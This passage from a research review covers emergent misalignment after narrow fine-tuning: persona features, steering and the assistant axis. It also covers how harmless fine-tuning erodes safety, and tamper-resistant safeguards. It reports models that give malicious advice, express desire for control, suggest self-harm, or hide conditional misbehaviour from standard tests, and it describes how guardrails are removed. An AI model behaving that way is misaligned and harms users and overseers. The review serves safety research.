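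The model's written reasoning fits that idea. Before the training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT while working out a reply. Afterwards it sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

### The comparison with helpful-only models

Wang and colleagues repeated both experiments on OpenAI's private helpful-only models. The results differed by training method:

| Training on wrong answers | Model | Effect of having had no safety training |
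|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | GPT-4o | No clear difference in misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning | o3-mini | Substantially more misalignment |

Betley and colleagues mention only the second result when they summarise this work, which makes safety training look more protective than it was overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own replies, whereas in fine-tuning it learns from replies that someone else supplies. The two experiments also used different models, so the training method may not be the only reason for the difference.

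### From 2.1 million features to ten

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations, *a*, as a sum of directions from a long fixed list:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

For any one token, nearly all the strengths, *f*, are zero, so a few directions account for most of the activations. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the texts in which its strength is highest. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The researchers trained it on activations from the base model behind GPT-4o, because they expected the important features to have formed during pre-training.

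They then narrowed the list in two steps. First they ran the 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after training on wrong answers, and calculated how much the average strength of each feature had changed:

Δ*f* = average *f* after training − average *f* before training

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. But a feature can rise without affecting what the model writes, so they then steered the original GPT-4o towards each of the 1,000 in turn. Ten features caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

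Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally dubious people, including a Nazi war criminal and a scheming character in fan fiction. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Steering the altered models away from it made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not that caused by bad legal advice.

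The increase in this one feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. It could give early warning too, because the feature was already more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment.

The ten features represent more than toxicity. Several respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews, and others to fiction. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour.

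### Why bad advice might bring out a bad character

In Wang and colleagues' explanation, a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of speaker. Malicious speakers give bad advice more often than helpful speakers do. When a developer trains the model on bad advice, the model can predict the examples better by imitating a malicious speaker more strongly, and this brings out that speaker's other habits too.

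A simplified calculation shows why this could happen quickly. Suppose a model is a mixture of two characters, one helpful and one malicious, and treat each training example as evidence about which of them is speaking. The odds on the malicious character then change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(example | malicious) / P(example | helpful)

Suppose the malicious character starts with a weight of 1 percent and gives wrong answers 90 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the helpful one. Each wrong answer in the training data multiplies the odds of the malicious character over the helpful one by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Each correct answer multiplies those odds by 0.10/0.95, or about 1/9.5.

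| Training examples so far | Weight of the malicious character |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One wrong answer | 15% |
| Two wrong answers | 77% |
| Three wrong answers | 98% |
| Three wrong answers, then three correct ones | 6% |

The same arithmetic explains what happens when the insecure code is requested for a class. A helpful character is about as likely as a malicious one to supply flawed code when a teacher asks for it, so the weights stay where they were.

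Real fine-tuning changes weights gradually and needs far more than three examples, so the numbers illustrate only the principle. The calculation also implies that training on any text typical of a malicious character should make the model act like that character. This prediction turned out to be wrong, or at least incomplete.

### Tracing the features to web pages

Vetter and colleagues tested this prediction in August 2026. They first looked for persona features in their four open-weight models and steered with 126 candidates, of which 25 caused misalignment. The strongest raised Gemma 3 27B's misalignment rate to 62 percent, compared with 35 percent after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest feature produced a rate of only 16 percent, lower than fine-tuning did. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers tried them.

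Next they ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the 23 features they analysed. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' developers haven't published the training data, so the documents came from a similar open collection. The ranking therefore shows what sort of text the features respond to, but not which pages produced the features.

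The researchers then fine-tuned three of the models on documents of this kind. They removed stray web formatting, kept the human author's wording and put a suitable question before each text. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, training on those raised the rate to as much as 10.8 percent, with only 5 percent of answers incoherent.

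The subject matter still made a difference. After training on question-and-answer pairs based on the villainous documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random documents. But the form of the text mattered too. The reason may have been the chat format or the phrasing typical of a language model, and the experiment didn't separate the two.

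This weakens the simplest version of the persona account, in which exposure to a villain's words is enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest a revised version, in which fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role. A web page about a villain doesn't do this, on their account, because nobody in it is speaking as the assistant. That seems plausible, but they haven't tested it directly.

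Two other results don't fit the account neatly. The features that rose most during fine-tuning didn't have the strongest steering effects, and some that were good at causing misalignment were poor at suppressing it. The method is also biased towards the persona account because it measures changes in features that an autoencoder has already listed, so it would miss any that fine-tuning created.

### Persona vectors and steering as prevention

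If fine-tuning strengthens a direction, developers could intervene during training instead of repairing the model afterwards. Anthropic explored this in its 2025 work on persona vectors, the trait directions mentioned in the previous section. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting these vectors, either during training or while the model is writing, changes the level of emergent misalignment.

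The preventive version adds the unwanted direction, such as "evil", to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it when training is finished, whereas ordinary detoxification subtracts it. Because the direction is already there during training, the weights don't have to move towards it to fit the bad examples. Adding the vector during training can therefore protect the model, even though adding it during use can make the model worse.

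A related method discourages the model from strengthening a chosen set of features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 percent across six kinds of training data, without making the model worse at the task it was learning. However, the misalignment came back with prolonged training. The evidence suggests that it returned through other features or layers, so blocking a known set of features isn't a permanent solution.

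### The assistant axis

Persona vectors describe single traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with researchers at Anthropic, looked for the direction that separates a chatbot's usual character from all the others it can play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

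*v* = average activations as the assistant − average activations in other roles

Moving the models along this axis towards the assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Moving them the other way made them more likely to take on a new identity, and harmful answers became slightly more common. When pushed very far in that direction, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Reversing this control therefore mostly makes the model's character easier to change, rather than making the model abusive. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

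The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it, the models wrote more like therapists and consultants. This suggests that the assistant's character came from helpful people in the pre-training text, just as the toxic persona seems to have come from unpleasant ones.

Models can also slide away from the assistant end during a conversation. In simulated chats, this happened mostly when the user was emotionally distressed or pressed the model about its own nature, and seldom when the user wanted help with code. To prevent it, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, *τ*, for the reading along the axis. If *x* is the list of activations and *v* has length 1, they replace *x* with:

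*x*(new) = *x* − *v* · min(*x · v* − *τ*, 0)

The formula raises the reading *x · v* to exactly *τ* if it is below *τ*; otherwise the second term is zero and nothing changes. They applied this to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the role-play prompts fell by nearly 60 percent, and the models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

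### How well the models recover

Training on good examples can reverse much of the damage. Wang and colleagues trained the copy of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned on secure code instead. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent after 120 examples by one of their counts, though they also say full suppression takes 200. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5 percent.

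But the model retrained on good health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had stopped the malicious behaviour from spreading to other subjects without fully undoing the habit of writing insecure code that caused it. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour also remained above their original level.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found traces of the problem after much more retraining. They retrained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, and it then looked almost completely normal on the standard questions. When the questions had a format resembling the original coding examples, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format.

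That remnant is small, but mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training left a much larger one. When 20 percent of the examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions and to 22.3 percent of the reformatted ones. A model could therefore pass a test that uses only ordinary questions and still behave badly in a particular setting. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models have learned "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts.

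It is still unclear whether retraining removes the malicious character or only suppresses it, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The results for reformatted questions are hard to explain if retraining removes the character.

### Inversion or the release of a learned character

OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o, which has no safety training, is a better baseline than most studies have for distinguishing the removal of guardrails from their reversal. Before any training on wrong answers, it had a misalignment score of 7 percent, with failures in a few narrow areas. In about half of them, it suggested suicide to users who had asked how to deal with a problem in their lives. Most of the others were unprompted lists of insults or reckless instructions. Training on wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the safety-trained GPT-4o ended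 up much the same after such training. Narrow training had therefore made the ordinary chatbot more misaligned than removing its safety training would have.

Betley and colleagues' test of a base model supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had no safety training to lose, yet it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code and not after training on secure code. They had to put their questions inside a programming task because the trained model answered everything with code. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, since some answers could count as either insecure code or malice.

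Some researchers see the effect as a loss of safety training instead. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) presents narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this view, because the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most. They caution that those models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Erosion may well contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models without safety training also became misaligned.

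This is an inversion of the model's behaviour, but the mechanism differs from the sign error that made GPT-2 write only explicit text, because nobody reversed a reward or a safety control. The better-supported explanation is that narrow training strengthens characters the model learned in pre-training and brings them into the assistant's replies. Safety training had kept those characters out of the ordinary chatbot's replies.

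### How far "misaligned" means "toxic"

These studies counted misaligned answers, not abusive ones. Wang and colleagues' definition of misalignment includes polite advice to rob a bank, but not necessarily sound advice given rudely. The two categories overlap when a model threatens someone, praises Nazis or tells a bored user to hurt themselves, as some of Betley and colleagues' models did.

How much the effects of narrow training overlap with toxic language depends on the training examples and the model. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. The three strongest features Vetter and colleagues identified in Gemma 2 led to grandiose claims to power, rigid rules about how men and women should behave, and rhetoric about mobilising the masses.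 Only some of this output would count as toxic language.

The experiments give good evidence that narrow training can make some models malicious on many subjects, but they don't measure how often those models insult users. The name "toxic persona" can make the link to toxic output look closer than it is. Wang and colleagues chose the name after reading the texts that activated the feature, many of which contained toxic speech. OpenAI's summary of the research calls the same feature the "misaligned persona".

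## How much safety is lost when a chatbot is fine-tuned for something else?

Most people who fine-tune a chatbot want it to answer customers, write better German or summarise documents, and their training examples contain neither abuse nor bad advice. This kind of tuning can still undo the developer's work to reduce toxicity. In two small open-weight models, one pass through a harmless training set raised the share of toxic texts they produced from about 1 percent to between 6 and 9 percent. The effect varies widely, and some harmless training sets leave a model as safe as before or safer.

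### Toxicity before and after harmless tuning

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) measured how fine-tuning changed the toxicity of small models from Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Microsoft (Phi). They gave each model 2,400 prompts: 1,000 drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 labelled severely toxic in the same dataset, and 400 about race, gender, age and religion. The models wrote up to 50 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. A hate-speech classifier scored each text, and any score above 0.5 counted as toxic. The classifier is designed to detect abuse aimed at a group, so it may miss a plain personal insult.

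The first experiment compared base models with the developers' own chat versions. In the second, the researchers trained the chat versions for one pass over Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of added ones. The table shows the share of toxic texts at each stage.

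| Model | Base model | Developer's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' training had cut toxicity by about a third in Llama 2 and by nine-tenths in Gemma 2. Fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset then undid 86 percent of the reduction in Llama 3.1 and 90 percent in Gemma 2. It undid none of the reduction in Llama 2, where training had reduced toxicity the least.

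On the randomly drawn prompts, Gemma 2B's rate of toxic output was 1.3 percent in the base model, 0.5 percent in the chat version, and 3.7 percent after the chat version was fine-tuned on Dolly. Judged by the outcome alone, this is inversion, although nobody had reversed a control. There is no result for a base Gemma trained on Dolly. If Dolly would have made the base model more toxic too, the increase over the base rate may have nothing to do with the safety training.

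To decide which differences to take seriously, Hawkins and colleagues used Bayesian estimation. They treated the score *y*ᵢⱼ of text *i* from model *j* as a draw from a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails:

*y*ᵢⱼ ~ t(*ν*, *μ*ⱼ, *σ*ⱼ)

Here *μ*ⱼ is the centre of the model's scores, *σ*ⱼ is their spread and *ν* sets how heavy the tails are. Starting from weak assumptions about *μ* and *σ*, they calculated the range of values for *μ*₁ − *μ*₂ that the data support for each pair of models. If that range excluded zero, they called the difference credible. They preferred this to an ordinary significance test because even a trivial difference can pass such a test with enough generated text.

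All four reductions in toxicity by developers were credible, as were the changes after fine-tuning on Dolly for every model except Llama 2, five of the six. The test uses a t-distribution, which gives outlying scores less weight, and in this data the toxic texts are the outliers. The test may therefore mostly compare typical texts, and the percentages are a better guide to how often a model produces toxic text.

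### Versions tuned by other people

The third experiment covered 12 popular models that other people had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face, the main site for open-weight models. Users had downloaded them more than 60,000 times in the previous month. Their toxicity was hard to guess from their purpose. A customer-support version of Gemma 2B produced toxic text 2.4 percent of the time and another version 6.7 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for the base model. In one version of Phi-3, the rate rose from 3.5 to 10.0 percent.

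Two versions of Llama 3.1, one tuned for Chinese and one for German, showed no credible difference from the original in how often they produced toxic output across the full set of prompts. On the severely toxic prompts, the rate was 7.2 percent for the original, 10.2 percent for the Chinese version and 5.7 percent for the German one.

The sample also included versions whose makers wanted fewer refusals. An "uncensored" Llama 2 had a toxicity rate of 10.0 percent, slightly above its base model. A similar version of Gemma 2 had a rate of only 0.8 percent, barely more than the chat version's 0.6, whereas fine-tuning the same model on the harmless Dolly dataset had raised its rate tenfold. One likely reason is that a model can complete a RealToxicityPrompts sentence politely without refusing anything, so removing its refusals doesn't necessarily make its output more toxic.

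None of the community versions came with published safety results. Anyone who downloaded one had to test it or trust it.

### Harmless data and harmful requests

Most other studies of harmless tuning measure compliance with harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, drew attention to the problem. The researchers tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B themselves. They tuned both models on Dolly and on Alpaca, another public set of general instructions. They also tuned Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions and answers about images.

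Each model trained on the data once, and Llama used the recommended settings. GPT-4 then graded each model's replies to 330 harmful requests in 11 categories on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows how often a reply got the worst grade.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
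| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own standard system prompt. Safety fell more in some categories than in others. Changing the weights more at each step, or using fewer examples per step, reduced safety further, but extra passes through the data didn't necessarily reduce it. When the researchers mixed refusals of harmful requests into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate fell from 31.8 to 19.7 percent at best, still far above its starting rate. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a handful of deliberately harmful examples broadly weakened both models' guardrails.

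In one of the two Dolly experiments on Llama 2, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.6 to 12.1 percent, while in the other, Hawkins and colleagues found no credible change in toxicity. The teams tuned the model in different ways, so the results are only loosely comparable.

### How far to trust the measurements

Training and testing both involve chance, and most studies tune a model once and test it once. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, checked how much chance affects the results. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on an equal number of Alpaca examples. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They scored each model by the share of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that it fulfilled.

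Every combination of model and data became substantially less safe, so the basic finding held up, but the size of the loss varied. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, one copy of the Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of the requests and another fulfilled 82 percent, a difference of about 40 requests. Results also varied when the researchers repeated the test on a single tuned model, generally more than they did for the original model.

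The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the download pages of the base versions, so it is unclear which versions the researchers fine-tuned. If they used the base versions, part of the increase came from teaching the models to answer questions at all. The variation between repeated runs would matter either way.

Hawkins and colleagues tuned each model on Dolly only once. The change in Llama 2, from 6.3 to 5.8 percent, is 12 texts out of 2,400 and could easily be chance. Gemma 2B's rise from 1.1 to 8.8 percent is about 185 texts, which is hard to attribute to chance.

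Fraser and colleagues also ran Perspective on the replies to hate-speech requests that the models hadn't refused. In Mistral, tuning on Dolly raised both the average toxicity of these replies and the worst scores. In Llama, the average changed much less, even though the model fulfilled more requests. Asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, the tuned Llama produced a mild remark about the economy, which scored 0.04, while the tuned Mistral produced a list of crude insults, which scored 0.90. SORRY-Bench's grader counted both replies as harmful.

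### Which harmless examples do the damage?

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on the Dolly and Alpaca questions with answers the model had written itself. This did far less damage, and with the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer after one pass. The main problem is therefore something in the datasets' original answers rather than the act of fine-tuning.

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the model's activations that separates complying with a harmful request from refusing it. They used it to estimate how far each training answer would push the model towards compliance. Then they fine-tuned models on the 1,000 riskiest examples in the Dolly dataset, the 1,000 least risky, or 1,000 chosen at random. The table gives the share of requests on one benchmark that drew a harmful reply.

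| Model | Before tuning | Random examples | Riskiest examples | Least risky examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 21.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 26.8% | 83.5% | 10.2% |

Fine-tuning on the least risky examples made both Llama models safer than before and left Qwen about the same. These examples were mostly classification, extracting facts from a passage, and answering questions about a supplied text. One asked whether cats have wings. The riskiest examples had longer answers and came disproportionately from brainstorming and open-ended questions. One asked how to trick a parent into believing the writer was ill, and the answer explained how. The label "harmless" doesn't quite fit that example, so some of the effect may come from mildly bad advice left in the data.

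Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, ranked training examples by their effect on the model's weights. They sampled five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples from across the ranking and trained Qwen3 8B on each. The share of test requests that drew harmful replies fell with each group, from 71 percent for the riskiest to 29, 10, 7 and then 3 percent for the safest. A ranking made with a Llama model also predicted the order for Qwen, which suggests that the risk depends partly on the examples and not only on the model.

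*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) links the loss of safety to the difference between how a model would have responded and how fine-tuning trains it to respond. Three chat models tuned on ordinary examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca kept almost all of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. On AdvBench, a set of such requests, their average harmfulness was between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. Safety fell when the models were trained to answer harmless requests they had at first tended to refuse, because under some conditions the habit of overriding a refusal spread to harmful requests.

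That result suggests a risk in correcting over-refusal. A business whose chatbot refuses customers' harmless questions would naturally train it on those questions with helpful answers. The training set would pass any check for toxic content, but it could still teach the model to refuse less often in general, including when requests are harmful. Wang, Hu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary business dataset of this kind, so how often this happens is unknown.

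### The elasticity account

These studies identify risky examples but don't fully explain why safety is so easy to lose. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness to the large quantity of pre-training data. After safety training has moved a model away from its pre-training behaviour, further training tends to move it back, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

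Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. With an efficient code, the expected length of a text with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₘ is about:

−Σₖ log₂ P(*x*ₖ | earlier tokens)

A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token it gave 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same task as training it to compress text.

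A model of limited size can't compress all its data equally well. It saves the most space overall by fitting the larger body of pre-training data closely and the smaller body of safety data loosely. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that puts its resources into the big city before the villages.

Now suppose someone adds a little new data. The fit to both older datasets gets worse, but not equally. If |*D*₁| is the size of the pre-training data, |*D*₂| the size of the safety data and Δ₁ and Δ₂ the changes in the model's divergence from each, then up to a constant factor:

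|*D*₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| · Δ₂

Fine-tuning a chatbot for something else changes its fit to the safety data more than its fit to the larger pre-training data, just as pulling on two springs joined end to end stretches the softer one further. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes roughly 10,000 times as much.

Ji and colleagues report results consistent with this in experiments on models of several types and sizes. Under further training, performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model had returned to its pre-training behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pre-trained on more data.

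The theorem makes strong simplifying assumptions. It treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and usually includes none of the old data. In the theorem, the damage also depends on the amount of new data and not on its content. DataShield's results are hard to reconcile with this, because fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from one end of Dolly took Llama 3 to 91 percent, while 1,000 from the other end took it to 2 percent.

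Elasticity also predicts that fine-tuning will remove guardrails rather than reverse them, because the model should return to its behavior before safety training and go no further. Hawkins and colleagues proposed a similar test. If fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training, its toxicity should approach that of its own base model. If the model is instead picking up habits from the new data, different models tuned on that data should end up with similar rates of toxicity.

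Their own figures partly support both explanations. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 finished close to their base models, as elasticity predicts. But the six chat versions, whose toxicity rates had ranged from 0.6 to 6.3 percent, all finished between 5.8 and 8.8 percent. Their final order also did not match the order of their base models, as a simple return would predict. Llama 2 had the most toxic base model and ended with the lowest rate, while Gemma 2B had the least toxic base model and ended with the highest. Learning from Dolly seems to explain this better than elasticity does, though four base models are too few to settle the question.

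### Rival explanations

Another account holds that the model keeps its sense of what is harmful and loses the link between that and its reply. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that 100 harmless examples could raise compliance with harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7 percent. They then read off, at each layer, which way the model was leaning for the first word of its reply:

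*m* = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

Before fine-tuning, *m* was positive by the last layers and the model refused. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and higher, so *m* never became positive. This fits the earlier finding that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. It also fits the results in DataShield, where the tuned Llama 3 still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones but was more inclined to answer both.

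Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. The sensitivity along a direction *v* in the space of weights is the average of (*g · v*)², where *v* has length 1 and *g* is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. The sharpness is the largest sensitivity over all directions. In one part of the final layer, the tuning multiplied the sharpness by 11.2 for refusals but by only about 1.2 for correct answers to science questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 10 percent, much less than refusals did.

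Sharpness measured after fine-tuning can't establish what caused the refusals to fail. The ease of restoring them is better evidence. A few safety examples brought them back, and starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase halved compliance with harmful requests without changing the weights. This suggests that the fine-tuned model could still identify harmful requests.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked how far a model's weights moved during training along a "harmful direction", a task vector made by training on unsafe replies. As Qwen3 8B learned from 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along this direction from 0 to about 6, while its safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1.0. Llama 3.1 declined more evenly on Alpaca, so the sudden drop isn't universal. Where it does occur, a model could pass a safety check halfway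 through training and still become unsafe by the end.

They had also built a safety direction by giving the original model extra DPO training. Harmless tuning hardly moved the weights along this direction, though one might expect it to move them backwards if it simply undid safety training. This is only weak evidence against the elasticity account, because extra training on an already safe model may not resemble what the developer originally did.

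Researchers disagree about whether the choice of fine-tuning examples affects how much safety is lost. Some blame a few unusual examples that change the model's weights in ways that work against its safety training. Guo and colleagues found comparable damage whether they used random examples, those that conflicted most with the safety training or those that conflicted least. They concluded that conflict can cause safety to collapse but isn't necessary for it. However, choosing examples by the rankings of Zhang and colleagues or of Wang, Zhang and colleagues made a very large difference to the damage. Both teams also tried older rankings based on gradients, which generally predicted the damage less well, so Guo and colleagues may have sorted their examples by a poor measure of risk. The model Guo and colleagues analysed most closely was also safety-trained on a dataset called Align-10k, and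 that training may be easier to undo than a large developer's full training.

### What the size of the loss depends on

The same data can affect similar models very differently. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 Alpaca examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 12.8 to 23.8 percent for Llama 3 and from 11.0 to 61.8 percent for Llama 3.1. With 10,000 Dolly examples, all three of their models ended between 78 and 81 percent.

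Fine-tuning on more data usually does more damage to safety. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000, Qwen's final safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3. But they made ten passes through each set, so the larger sets also meant many more training steps, and the drop could have come from the extra examples, the extra steps or both. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA limited the early loss of safety but gave less protection as the data grew.

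Larger models may hold up better. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 Dolly examples ranked riskiest using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the 14-billion version gave harmful replies 55 percent of the time and the 32-billion version 29 percent. But the drop might also occur because a ranking made for a small model suits larger ones less well. Nearly all the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading chatbots.

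The loss of safety also depends on the task a chatbot is tuned for. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples of summarising, coding, translating or classifying. Coding weakened safety the most overall. It raised compliance with requests for malicious code from 12 to 48 percent in GPT-4o-mini and from 39 to 90 percent in Llama. Training on translation lowered compliance with those requests in all three models.

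Fine-tuning barely weakened the guardrails against writing harmful text, including racist mockery. Before tuning, all three models refused all 50 such requests, and none of the 12 tuned versions answered more than two. Results were worse when the user supplied the text and asked for a translation, with prompts drawn largely from collections of hateful and biased statements. GPT-4o-mini answered 92 percent of these requests even before tuning. Llama's rate rose from 29 percent to between 43 and 100 percent, depending on the task it had been tuned for, while Gemini's stayed level or fell. Llama's loss of safety would not have shown up in a test limited to requests to write abuse.

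The company running a fine-tuning service can also limit the damage. When Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's service in 2025, the model fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. According to the service's log, OpenAI checked each new model against its usage policies before switching it on, and the researchers suspect there were other safeguards they couldn't see. But the tuned model's replies to some hate-speech requests were nastier than the original's, and included a death threat over voting and a sexual insult aimed at the user.

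## Can guardrails be made to survive further training?

No known guardrail inside an open-weight model dependably survives a determined attempt to remove it. Leaving dangerous facts out of a model's pre-training data has kept them out more durably, but this doesn't seem to work for toxic language. Companies that keep a model's weights on their own servers can also inspect the training data, test the tuned model and filter its replies.

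### Who has to apply the defence

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they are applied. A developer can build protection into the weights before releasing a model. Other defences change the later fine-tuning, for instance by adding safety examples, or repair the model afterwards, so they need the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can impose these defences on its customers, but nobody can impose them on a person who has downloaded the weights.

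Preventive steering adds an unwanted direction to a model's activations during fine-tuning, so it protects the model only if the person tuning it wants the protection. Pruning changes the weights, so copies of the model keep it, but training on 30 harmful examples restored much of what it had suppressed.

### Rehearsing the tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build in tamper resistance by rehearsing the tampering while they trained the guardrail. They call the method TAR, for tampering attack resistance. Their main aim was to stop Llama 3 8B from giving out knowledge useful for making weapons. They first gave the model an ordinary guardrail, which scrambled its activations on dangerous text. Then they repeated this cycle 750 times:

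1. Fine-tune temporary copies of the model for 64 steps, as someone trying to recover the knowledge might.
2. Measure how unsafe the copies have become.
3. Discard the copies and adjust the original weights so that the same tampering would do less damage next time.

If *θ* is the model's weights and *δ* is the change that a rehearsal makes to them, TAR looks for weights that minimise:

*λ* · *L*(unsafe, at *θ* + *δ*) + *L*(general, at *θ*)

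The first loss is high when the tampered copy is unsafe. The second is high when the original has become worse at ordinary text or its activations on such text have changed. The number *λ* sets their relative weight.

The difficulty is that *δ* itself depends on *θ*. For a model with a single weight, the slope of the first loss would be:

*L*′(*θ* + *δ*) · (1 + *δ*′(*θ*))

Calculating *δ*′ requires tracing each weight's effect through all 64 steps of the rehearsal, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR therefore treats *δ*′ as zero. It measures the slope at the tampered weights and uses it to adjust the original ones, ignoring how that adjustment affects the next rehearsal.

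The results also depended on how "unsafe" was defined. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model so that tampered copies would predict dangerous text badly, the copies did badly for the first few steps and then regained the ability. It worked better to train for high entropy in the copies, meaning they spread probability over many possible tokens instead of favouring a few. The copies then stayed uncertain throughout the rehearsed tampering.

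The researchers tested the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, many of which they had not used in the rehearsals. The table gives the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about each subject, where guessing would score 25 percent.

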